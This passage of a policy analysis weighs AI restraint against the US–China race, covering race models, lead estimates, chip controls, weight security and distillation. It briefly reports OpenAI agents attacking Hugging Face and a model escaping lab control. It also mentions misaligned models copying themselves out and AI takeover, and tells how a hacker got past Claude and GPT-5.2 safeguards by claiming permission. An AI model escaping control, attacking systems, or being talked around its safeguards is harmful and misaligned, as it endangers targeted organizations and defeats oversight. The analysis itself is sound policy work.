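To verify a waiting period, an inspector needs to know which staff and agents used a new model and for what, which only someone with access to the lab's internal records could check. The rules would also need to define a model that "advances the frontier", or a lab could make many small improvements and claim that none triggered the waiting period. To verify a delay in pretraining, the inspector needs to see whether the chips stood idle or did other training. Such a check would have settled the argument over Anthropic's six weeks, and embedded evaluators could do it now. To verify a cap on computing power, officials need to count the chips and separate research from serving customers.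 A promise to hold back unsafe models is the hardest to check, because the inspector must judge whether the safeguards are adequate, and experts may disagree about that even with all the evidence.

An agreement with China would need all this and also a way to find secret projects. Evaluators inside DeepSeek or Alibaba could report on what those companies were doing, but they could not discover a secret project somewhere else. Finding one would require a good record of where China's advanced chips are. Export controls make that record harder to get, because China would have to declare chips smuggled in violation of American law. China would want the same assurance about American government projects, and it might not trust an American nonprofit such as METR to provide it.

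Experts who spoke to Nolan compared a possible deal to nuclear arms control. Arms inspectors can count missiles and silos, whereas a lab can copy a model in secret or discover a better training method without any new equipment. But frontier training needs very large numbers of chips, which inspectors could watch.

Inspectors must detect violations quickly as well as accurately, and speed matters as much as accuracy. If one side cheats and gains a month on the other for every month it goes undetected, an inspector who notices after six weeks leaves the other side time to respond, but with a lead of 6 to 12 months, noticing after a year may be too late. An agreement would also have to settle in advance what the other side may do when it finds a violation, since a country that has slowed its own labs cannot immediately make up the lost progress.

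None of this machinery exists between the two countries. *America First* does not favor an immediate global slowdown, but it argues that governments should build this machinery before they need it, because rules written in a hurry could leave a few large firms in control of the market.

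## How the answer depends on the kind of risk

People who disagree about restraint often have different dangers in mind, and restraint works differently against each. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the danger came from one lab's own models. If each developer's model is an independent hazard of this sort, one developer's care lowers the total risk whatever the others do. Bessent has in mind a race in which the country that gets the strongest AI first decides what happens to everyone else. A third danger comes from criminals and terrorists, who hardly care who is first, only whether some capable model will help them.

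### A race that the first to arrive decides

Suppose that whoever first reaches some decisive capability settles the outcome, and nobody else's model matters afterwards. Let *q* be the chance that a Western lab gets there first, *w* the risk of disaster if it does, and *c* the risk of disaster if a Chinese lab does. The total risk is then

*R* = *qw* + (1 − *q*)*c*

Some invented numbers show how restraint can help or hurt:

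| Case | *q* | *w* | *c* | *R* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restraint | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.22 |
| Large safety gain, small loss of lead | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| Small safety gain, large loss of lead | 0.7 | 0.18 | 0.4 | 0.246 |

If Western labs halve their own risk and their chance of winning drops by 10 percentage points, total risk falls by more than a quarter. If their chance of winning drops by 20 points and their own risk by only 2, total risk rises.

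To find the break-even point, suppose restraint cuts *w* by *d* and *q* by *p*. The new total is (*q* − *p*)(*w* − *d*) + (1 − *q* + *p*)*c*. Subtracting the old total leaves *p*(*c* − *w*) − (*q* − *p*)*d*, so restraint lowers the risk when

(*q* − *p*)*d* > *p*(*c* − *w*)

The left side is the safety gain multiplied by the chance that a Western lab still wins, because the gain only matters if a Western lab wins. The right side is the lost chance of winning multiplied by the extra danger of a Chinese win. Solving for *p* gives the largest loss worth accepting, *qd*/(*c* − *w* + *d*). With the numbers in the table, a safety gain of 0.1 justifies any reduction in *q* of less than 0.3, but a gain of 0.02 justifies a reduction of only about 0.08.

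The critics' case therefore depends heavily on Chinese labs being more dangerous. If *c* equals *w*, any safety gain is worth having, even for a Western lab that will probably lose.

### If China wins without a disaster

The formula so far counts only disasters, but many critics would also see a safe Chinese victory as a serious loss. Let *k* be the size of that loss as a fraction of a disaster, so that 0 means it doesn't matter who wins if there is no disaster, and 1 means a safe Chinese victory is as bad as a disaster. The expected loss from a Chinese win then rises from *c* to *c* + (1 − *c*)*k*, which replaces *c* in both the formula and the break-even condition.

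With *k* at 0.25, the expected loss from a Chinese win rises from 0.4 to 0.55. The three totals in the table become 0.235, 0.19 and 0.291, so the good trade still lowers the total, and the bad one raises it by more than before. The good trade stops lowering the total only when *k* reaches 1, where the total is 0.28 with or without restraint. On these numbers, someone would reject the good trade only if they thought a safe Chinese victory was worse than a catastrophe. With a smaller safety gain or a larger loss of lead, a much lower *k* would be enough to reject it.

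In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) include a similar loss in their model and argue that self-interest could still lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

### *Racing to the Precipice*

So far we have treated *w* as a number that restraint changes. In a real race, developers watch their rivals when choosing how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of that choice.

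Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is its chance of avoiding disaster, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30 percent chance of causing one. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. Enmity is much the same as *k*, except that here every team feels it toward every other.

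The model is easiest to follow when all the teams know each other's capabilities. Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety level *s*. The second team can overtake it only by cutting its own safety level to just below *s* − Δ, which is also its chance of success. If it holds back, the leader succeeds with probability *s*, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the second team. The second team is indifferent between the two options when *s* = Δ/*e*. The leader can therefore set its safety level as high as Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1, without tempting the second team to overtake.

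With an enmity of 1, a lead of 0.4 allows a safety level of only 0.4, which means a 60 percent chance of disaster. If enmity falls to 0.5, the same lead allows a safety level of 0.8, and the chance of disaster falls to 20 percent. As in Amodei's plan, a developer's lead limits how careful it can be, but lower enmity lets it be more careful with the same lead.

The formulas in the paper give the following chances of disaster when μ is 2, so that differences in capability can matter up to twice as much as dropping every precaution:

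| Teams and enmity | Teams know nobody's capability | Each knows only its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity between teams never makes the race safer, and adding teams usually doesn't either. Surprisingly, the race becomes more dangerous when teams know their positions in it. Teams that know nothing about their positions all choose the same safety level, but a leader that knows it has a close rival cuts its precautions to stay ahead.

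Outside evaluators inside labs would mainly check whether a lab is keeping its promises, whereas the knowledge in the model is about how capable each team is. The model is therefore not in itself an argument against such evaluators, though they could do harm if they revealed how close the race was.

The model assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster, so it leaves out the case of a careless runner-up whose agents escape. It also assumes that added safety always slows a team at the same rate, although some alignment work makes models more useful. Finally, each team chooses its safety level only once, so no team can slow down, see whether a rival follows, and then speed up again.

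### When rivals can see each other stop

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) adds time and observation. In its model, two firms advance a technology at the same speed, and each decides when to stop for good. The risk of disaster depends on how far the leading firm has gone, and the risk ends when both firms have stopped.

If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite point, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will see this and do the same. If detection is too slow, each firm's racing can keep the other racing until disaster. If each firm thinks the other is likely enough to be a fanatic that will never stop, they always race until disaster. When trust is moderate, faster detection can at first make matters worse, because each firm is tempted to wait for proof that the other has stopped.

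These results support the case for verification before a joint slowdown, but they also imply that mediocre verification may be worse than none. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that the model may apply to America and China, but it assumes two identical firms that cannot restart. It is therefore little help in understanding a country that is ahead and wants to use part of its lead to work on safety.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a bleaker model, in which the winner's advantage leads players to race no matter how large the shared catastrophe would be. Whether fear of disaster restrains a race in these models evidently depends on their assumptions about the prize and about what rivals can see.

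### The frustrated laggard

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) found that a larger lead is not always safer, although Armstrong and his co-authors treat it that way.

In the model, two states compete to be the first to successfully deploy a powerful technology. Each period, a state's knowledge may grow, and the state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The most powerful version gives it the best chance of winning but also the greatest chance of a disaster that hurts both states. A state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can deploy safely. Losing is always less bad than a disaster, though high enmity makes it nearly as bad.

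A state that is far behind, with technology that barely works, has no reason to gamble, so it waits. A state that is behind but has a decent chance of winning, and badly wants not to lose, may deploy its best technology before it understands the risks. If it caught up, it could get the same performance more safely and would take fewer chances. The leader may also take more risks, to end the race before its rival causes a disaster. A close race is therefore safer than an unequal one when enmity is high and the laggard is fairly capable, but a clear lead is safer when enmity is moderate or the laggard is weak.

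This is a problem for plans that rely on holding China back, because Chinese labs are capable and the two governments distrust each other. If chip controls raise *q* from 0.9 to 0.95 but make Chinese labs so desperate that *c* rises from 0.4 to 0.6, the total risk stays at 0.22, with *w* still at 0.2. If *c* stayed at 0.4, the total would fall to 0.21.

A little experimental evidence supports the idea. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. They also responded to what their opponent had just done. But how people play a game is weak evidence of how the Chinese government or DeepSeek would behave.

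The other main result is that safety research can make a disaster more likely overall. In one example with low enmity, neither state uses its most powerful technology if each attempt carries more than about a 20 percent risk of disaster, but both use it at every stage if the risk is below about 17 percent. Research that cuts the risk from 21 percent to 16 therefore moves both states from never using the technology to using it at every stage. Economists call this risk compensation, as when drivers go faster because their brakes are better. Stafford and colleagues do not conclude that safety research is harmful. When enmity is high, states may already be willing to deploy their riskiest technology, so making it safer helps. Large improvements also help more reliably than small ones.

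In their model, knowledge grows at a fixed average rate whatever the states do, so neither state can slow down or speed up its research, or copy or steal the other's. The model also leaves out private companies. It can show why a particular gap might be dangerous, but not how much of a lead America would lose by being careful.

### Misuse and the least guarded model

Everyone's protection against misuse depends on the least guarded capable model, regardless of which lab is ahead, because attackers can switch to whichever model will help them. A safeguard on a Western model delays them only until they can download an equivalent without safeguards, which may take months.

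Cyberattacks already show this pattern. On November 24, 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, which reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers were combining security professionals' testing software with what the agency called "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers provide illicit access to models that a company runs on its own computers.

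CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) describes how little skill an AI-assisted hack can take. Eric Loui of the security firm CrowdStrike said that attackers were getting good results from older open models such as DeepSeek's, whose safeguards are easy to overcome. In an attack on a healthcare organization in Argentina, a hacker named the target and asked for a way in, and the AI agent found and exploited a flaw within 90 minutes.

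In June, Tom Uren, who writes a newsletter on cybersecurity policy, argued from such developments that trying to keep dangerous models from criminals is "an unwinnable battle" and that governments should concentrate on defense (Uren 2026, *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*). His main example shows that Western safeguards can also fail without any Chinese involvement. A hacker in Addis Ababa used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. He got past the models' safeguards mostly by claiming that he had permission to test the companies. In more than 1,000 sessions, Claude flagged nine violations and GPT-5.2 flagged one.

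Uren is probably right about ordinary hacking, but the NCSC's report is weaker evidence about the most advanced abilities. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency stressed that none of the weaknesses was new and that the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. The attackers mainly gained speed, persistence and low costs. A week later, the NCSC warned of a larger change. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test built by Britain's AI Security Institute, and that the test contained no planted flaw. Delaying criminals' access to abilities like these is worth much more than refusing help with attacks that older open models can already carry out.

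### What defenders can do with the time

Defenders can use the same models to find their own weaknesses first. A British government case study, *When AI leaves the lab*, describes a month of such work across nine government organizations. The models found flaws spanning several connected services, which traditional scanners can't detect. The work cost £13,000 in model usage fees, and the organizations fixed every critical weakness.

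Software makers are doing this on a larger scale. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes NCSC head Richard Horne as saying that major companies now fix hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update. The project that maintains the core of the Linux operating system had patched more than a thousand in the previous month.

A delay of a few months can substantially reduce the number of systems open to attack. If defenders repair a tenth of the remaining vulnerable systems each month, 73 percent of the original targets are still vulnerable after three months and 53 percent after six. The benefit lasts after the unguarded model arrives, because repaired systems stay protected against those flaws.

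After a flaw is found, someone still has to write the fix and every user has to install it. CyberScoop notes that widespread patching of flaws found by AI appears to have contributed to outages in the United States. The NCSC recommends ordinary good practice, which it says would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. It also expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because autonomous defenses are still immature. A few months would help much less against biological weapons, since a vaccine takes longer to develop and distribute than a software patch.

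Slowing development and withholding a model from the public can have opposite effects here. Suppose an equally capable open-weight model will appear in a year whatever Western labs do. A lab that finishes its own model today and shares it only with defenders gives them a year to prepare. If the lab delays training by three months, they get nine months. But a lab that builds the model early also has to keep it under control inside the company, which OpenAI failed to do in July.

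## How large the American lead is and what a slowdown would cost

In 2026, estimates of the American lead over China ranged from a couple of weeks to nine months. A two-month delay would lose a lead of a couple of weeks but not one of nine months.

Assessments of Moonshot's Kimi K3 differed widely in July. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reported that it had "all but erased" the American lead. It had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that it had overturned the usual estimate of a six-to-eight-month lead, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S. to couple of weeks*. But the British and American governments' *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary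 Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found in tests that it was significantly worse at hacking than the newest frontier models. These assessments can all be true, because a model can be excellent at building web pages and much weaker at breaking into computers.

### Three months or eight?

Most measurements compare the best open-weight models with the best closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private. Chinese labs make the strongest open-weight models, so the result is a reasonable guide to the gap between the two countries.

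The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs its own tests. It evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April (CAISI, 2026) and published an assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in July. In Britain, AISI has compared open and closed models on hacking. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a general index and also has a cybersecurity index, which Barry used in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The most recent estimate, in Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), uses an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

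| Measured by | Model | Abilities | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models since January | General | 4 on average |
| Barry, October | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |
| Raschka, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 3 |

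Estimates of the lead vary partly with the kind of task. AISI found that GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, on short hacking tasks. On long exercises in simulated networks, it matched only Opus 4.5, released in November 2025.

The measured gap also depends on the choice of benchmarks. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train for a public test, either deliberately or because its questions ended up in the training data. CAISI's eight-month figure rests partly on private tests, and Doolpa's *NIST CAISI Evaluation Lands* (2026) reports that some developers criticized the evaluation for this. Private tests are harder for outsiders to check, but they are probably a better guide to how a model handles unfamiliar work.

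Raschka's figure also depends on the date of measurement. For each open-weight model, he finds the day when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score, and counts the days since. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on November 4 and 93 days behind on December 3, though neither model had changed. By this method, the lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model.

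The ranking can change within weeks. When Moonshot began selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23, only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher on Artificial Analysis's main index, according to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026). Anthropic released the stronger Fable 5.2 seventeen days later. Raschka's figures put DeepSeek-R1, which caused alarm in January 2025, 130 days behind at its release, further behind than Kimi K3 (95 days) or Kimi K3.1 Pro.

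A fair estimate of the American lead in general abilities is three to eight months, with the latest models toward the lower end. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones in 2025. They came close, but were still months behind on most of these measures a year later.

### What the measurements miss

None of these comparisons can include unreleased models. Anthropic had Mythos in April 2026, but the public got its successor, Fable 5, only in June, so measuring from public releases may date American progress a couple of months late. Chinese labs may have unreleased models too, though they have less reason to hold back a finished one if they want to catch up. The true American lead is probably somewhat longer than public releases suggest, but only the labs know by how much.

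Benchmarks also tend to overstate the ability of models that do well on short, tidy problems. Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and analyzing data. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that no model could reliably do the work to Epoch's standard, but open-weight models struggled even where the task was well defined.

A lagging model can still be dangerous, because for misuse, what it can do matters more than how many months it is behind. In another Epoch experiment, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, without human help. It worked out the attacks from security fixes that had not yet reached users (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). It could not do the same to Chrome.

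### From more chips to faster research

Avi Parrack of the research group Forethought thinks America's real advantage is its computing power, not the number of months it is ahead. He assumes that slowing AI development would be good for safety and asks whether the American lead is large enough to allow it. One way to slow down, he suggests, is to cap the computing power that labs use for research while they keep selling and using their existing models.

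He puts the national totals at about nine to one in America's favor. Other estimates are similar. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, Dan Wang of the Hoover Institution gives a ratio of about seven to one and a lead of six to nine months. Bogaart and her colleagues report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 percent is in China, also a ratio of about seven to one. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* gives an older estimate of ten to one. The location of chips is an imperfect guide, since Chinese companies can rent chips abroad.

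A lab does research with its own chips rather than all the chips in its country. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much computing power as its Chinese counterpart.

With more chips, a lab can run more experiments at once and more AI agents to design them. But research speeds up by less than the increase in chips, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Parrack thinks having 3.5 times the chips may make research about 1.9 times as fast when both sides have equally capable models. His two figures fit a rule in which speed rises with the square root of computing power, since √3.5 is about 1.9.

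If that is right, an American lab could cut its research computing to 29 percent of the present level and still keep up with an equally capable Chinese lab that devoted the same share of its chips to research as the American lab does now. Parrack suggests using, for example, twice as much computing for research as China does. By the square-root rule, American research would then be about 1.4 times as fast as China's, so the lead would keep growing while the remaining chips went to safety, security and customers.

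The extra chips would be useful even if research went no faster. With nine times the computing power, the United States can run about nine times as many AI workers, including several defenders for every Chinese attacker. If China put half its chips into research and the United States matched that amount once, Parrack calculates, America would have about 17 times as much computing power as China left for using AI. If four American labs each matched it, the ratio would still be 14. Having more AI workers may matter less in cyberattacks, though, because one attacker needs only one opening.

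Parrack calls the compute advantage a multiyear lead, and a rough calculation supports him. Bogaart and her colleagues report that the AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 each year since 2024. At that rate, a country with a ninth of America's computing power would need about 2.4 years to reach America's current level.

### Why hasn't the gap widened?

The recent record weakens this argument. If American labs did research 1.9 times as fast as Chinese ones, the gap would grow by nearly six months a year. Instead, the Chinese lag at release fell from 130 days for R1 to 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro. AISI found that the gap in hacking ability had also shrunk, from 6–10 months in earlier tests to 4–7 months.

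Chinese labs must be making up the difference somehow, perhaps by copying American models or because following is easier than leading. Parrack's argument also allows that computing power may matter more as AI agents do more of the research, in which case his figure of 1.9 would fit the next few years better than the past two. Nobody has yet observed such an advantage between the two countries, so planning a long slowdown around it seems unwise.

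Parrack raises the possibility that China could pool its chips in one project while American companies keep theirs separate. Pooling would reduce the American advantage but probably not remove it. If the largest American lab had a fifth of American computing power, it would still have 1.8 times as much as all of China, enough for research about 1.3 times as fast. China would also have to take chips from companies that use them to serve customers.

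He also considers what would happen if America lost its lead by accident. By his figures, an American lab that fell three months behind and then returned to full speed would catch up in a little over three months. But it would first have to notice that it was behind, which is hard when both sides keep their best models private. More chips would also have to be enough to overcome the Chinese lead, and the calculation might no longer hold if China used its time ahead to automate its own research.

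Parrack estimates that OpenAI has already lost weeks to months to accidents, which is about as long as the delay some of the proposed slowdowns would cause.

### What the proposed delays would cost

Eli Lifland's AI Futures Project has a computer model of AI progress, which Lifland uses to estimate how much each of these proposals would delay two milestones. The first is AI that does research as well as the best people and so fully automates AI development. The second is AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

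| Measure | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automated white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The second delay is longer, presumably because the waits add up over several generations of AI models. For Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining, the forecasting model's estimate is only two or three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low.

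These figures are medians from very wide ranges. Lifland assumed that the longer waiting period would start in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement in a model, which he calls generous. Labs that could exempt minor upgrades would lose less time. He assumed that the lab would keep to the 14-day version throughout the period when AI speeds up its own development.

Suppose all the leading American labs adopted a measure, Chinese labs carried on unaffected, and both countries would otherwise advance at the same speed. A two-week delay would then use up 15 percent of the three-month lead Raschka estimates, or 6 percent of the eight months CAISI found. A two-month delay would use up about two thirds of the shorter lead but only a quarter of the longer one. By the second milestone, the longer waiting period would have used up all of the shorter lead and about half of the longer one.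 The 14-day wait therefore seems to give up little of the lead unless the lead is only a couple of weeks, while the 60- to 90-day wait is acceptable only if the lead is at the longer end or China slows down too.

If America slowed down, China probably would too, somewhat. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, divide Chinese progress into what comes from the country's own chips, talent and data, and what comes from America through smuggled chips, copying or espionage. An American slowdown would reduce part of what comes from America. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, count this as a benefit of slowing at home. The figures above are therefore close to a worst case, though nobody knows how much they overstate the loss.

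A much stronger measure shows how far the answer depends on Parrack's estimate of research speed. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that labs shift chips from research that makes models more capable to serving customers and safety research. They roughly estimate that capping capability research at 15 percent of a lab's computing power from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", or runaway self-improvement, by a year. In their example, a lab today spends 64 percent of its computing power on such research.

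A cut from 64 percent to 15 percent would roughly halve a lab's research speed under the square-root rule. If American labs are 1.9 times as fast as Chinese labs, the cut would leave them about 10 percent slower than the Chinese labs, and their lead would shrink by about a month a year. If they have no real speed advantage now, as the recent record suggests, their lead would shrink by about six months a year, and a lead of three or four months would be gone within the first year. Larsen and Dean don't expect the year gained to be enough to prevent an AI takeover. They want governments to use it to set up a more lasting system of control.

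### Chip controls

All these estimates assume that China stays short of chips. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that American export controls are really about AI rather than chips. Training GPT-4 took roughly 25,000 graphics processors, and experts expect a leading model to need millions by 2030. Efficient programming can make up for a small shortage, but hardly for one in the millions.

Parrack asks what would happen if America slowed down and the controls failed. If Chinese labs tripled their computing power while American labs added none, an American lab's compute advantage would fall from 3.5 times to about 1.2 times, and its research would be only 8 percent faster. A cap that would previously have left America ahead would then quickly end its lead. Anthropic draws a similar contrast between two scenarios for 2028. In one, Washington tightens the controls and America keeps its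 compute advantage. In the other, Chinese companies exploit the loopholes and catch up.

One of the largest loopholes was that Chinese labs could rent Nvidia chips in overseas data centers without importing any. Since November 19, 2026, a US rule has required licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster, a law firm, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, November 2026). *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026) cites unnamed sources who say that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely.

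That would change the measured gap a lot. A model two months behind at release is eight months behind by the time it is replaced if that takes six months, and 14 months behind if it takes a year. Other Chinese labs might release something better in the meantime, but the rule applies to them too.

Chinese companies have other ways to get chips. *Why America Wins*, an earlier AI Futures Project forecast, predicted that China would keep smuggling some chips and wafers in 2027 and 2028 while its main chipmaker, SMIC, was still trying to catch up. SMIC's chips perform worse, and more of them are defective. The most advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML has built. If Moonshot's reported fears are accurate, Chinese labs have so far adapted mostly by finding other routes to American chips, and much less by replacing them.

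The new rule will also take time to work. Chinese labs keep the models they have already trained and the chips they already own, so losing rented chips affects their next generation of models most. An American slowdown in January 2027 would begin before the rule had done much to hold China back.

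## Whether securing model weights protects the lead

Chip controls limit what Chinese labs can train, but a lab that obtained the weights of a finished American model would not need to train it. The argument against restraint therefore applies poorly to a promise to guard weights, or to hold a model back until the lab can guard it. Such a promise slows the lab somewhat, but it also helps keep the weights from its rivals. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China could take much of it overnight by stealing weights, copying models' outputs or learning the labs' research secrets.

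### What a thief would get

Someone who stole a model's weights would immediately have the result of a costly training run in a single file. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. RAND calls weights the "crown jewels" of a developer's work in its 2024 report on securing them.

But a thief who stole the weights would still need chips to run the model. If China has a ninth of America's computing power, it could run only about a ninth as many copies. A thief also wouldn't get the training data, the code or the engineers' understanding of what worked, all of which are needed to build the next model. If American labs finished a much better model six months later, they would be ahead again until the next theft. This protection is weakening, though, because models now do much of the work of building their successors, so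 a stolen model could also help the thief with research.

Weight security has a second benefit unrelated to China. Many of the barriers that stop a thief from copying a model out of a lab would also stop a misaligned model from copying itself out.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND wrote *Securing AI Model Weights* with Dan Lahav, the chief executive of the security company Irregular. The report identifies 38 distinct kinds of attack and assesses which attackers could carry out each. It then defines five security levels according to which attackers each should stop.

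| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Standard operations by the most capable state agencies and similar institutions |
| SL5 | Those institutions' top-priority operations |

RAND found that SL5 is not yet possible, as Anthropic noted when it dropped its promise to pause alone. SL4 and SL5 matter most for the race with China because they are designed to stop attackers that include Chinese intelligence agencies. The lower levels still help prevent misuse by keeping the strongest models from criminals.

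Labs don't publish which security level they have reached. *Security*, an undated talk on the research group FAR.AI's website, estimated that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3, and that a few might be starting on SL4. This is one person's guess, but it suggests a determined state could still steal the weights from most of them.

### What the labs have promised

Nearly all published safety frameworks cover weight security, but the details vary. In its 2025 framework, Google recommended SL2 for models that could give significant help with chemical or biological weapons, and SL4 for models that could fully automate AI research. OpenAI's framework requires stronger security once a model reaches its High threshold.

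When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it adopted security measures designed to stop criminal groups, corporate spies and most insiders, but not the most sophisticated insiders or states that target the company specifically. Its 2026 policy only recommends that the industry as a whole protect against the most capable states. Anthropic has therefore promised a good deal of protection against criminals but much less against the Chinese state, whose theft critics of restraint should worry about most.

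Anthropic's delay to pretraining in November 2026 is the clearest case of a lab holding back a model until the lab could protect it better. When Amodei explained the delay, he effectively admitted that the existing protection was not good enough for the next model.

### When is a delay worth it?

Suppose, with invented numbers, that America leads by eight months and that a theft would erase the lead. If the chance of a theft is 30 percent without better security, the expected lead is 0.7 × 8, or 5.6 months. If labs could cut that chance to 10 percent by taking an extra month to improve security, the expected lead would rise to 0.9 × 7, or 6.3 months, despite the delay.

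The same delay would be a mistake if the lead were only three months, because it would reduce the expected lead from 2.1 months to 1.8. With these chances of theft, a delay is worthwhile only if it uses up less than about 22 percent of the lead, which is nearly eight weeks of an eight-month lead but about 20 days of a three-month one. Anthropic probably lost only a few days of progress during its six-week delay, within even the 20-day limit, because most of its research continued.

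Google DeepMind has pointed out that one careful lab can't protect the lead alone. If three labs have equally good models and each has an independent 10 percent chance of having its weights stolen, the chance of at least one theft is 27 percent. Perfect security at one lab lowers that only to 19 percent, while halving the risk at all three lowers it to 14 percent. This is a good reason for a common security standard, which, unlike a joint slowdown, would help America even without China's agreement.

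### Copying a model from its answers

A lab can distill a strong model without its weights, using only the model's answers to many questions. Developers routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions, as Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) acknowledges. Anthropic objects to other labs distilling Claude through false accounts, in violation of its terms. The copying lab still needs its own model and chips, and it gets only the abilities that show up in the answers. A model's written reasoning is especially valuable because it shows how the model reached an answer.

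In that February 23 post, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a congressional committee the same month that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions to collect its models' outputs.

The numbers in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, were much larger:

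| Lab | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Rough average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

Each daily average is the total divided by the number of days it covers. The totals alone can mislead, because DeepSeek's is about half of Moonshot's but Anthropic counted it over only two weeks. Anthropic also accused SenseTime of buying records of other people's exchanges with Claude. It accused MiniMax of setting up a shell company to resell access to American models, probably so that MiniMax could collect the models' answers.

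Anthropic also accuses Moonshot and DeepSeek of secretly forwarding some of their customers' requests to Claude. It says it counted almost 300,000 such requests from Moonshot in one ten-day period, made by customers who thought they were using Moonshot's Kimi model. If this is true, people who tested Kimi through Moonshot's own service may sometimes have been testing Claude. Tests of the downloaded weights would not have that problem.

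OpenAI made its own accusation against Moonshot on September 30. It blamed people associated with the company for part of a coordinated campaign against its reasoning models, but offered no hard evidence of the link (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*).

### The replies from China

After American officials accused Moonshot of copying in July, China's Commerce Ministry flatly denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that distillation was widespread in both countries, according to the summary in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. The second point is true of distillation in general, but it doesn't address the charge about false accounts.

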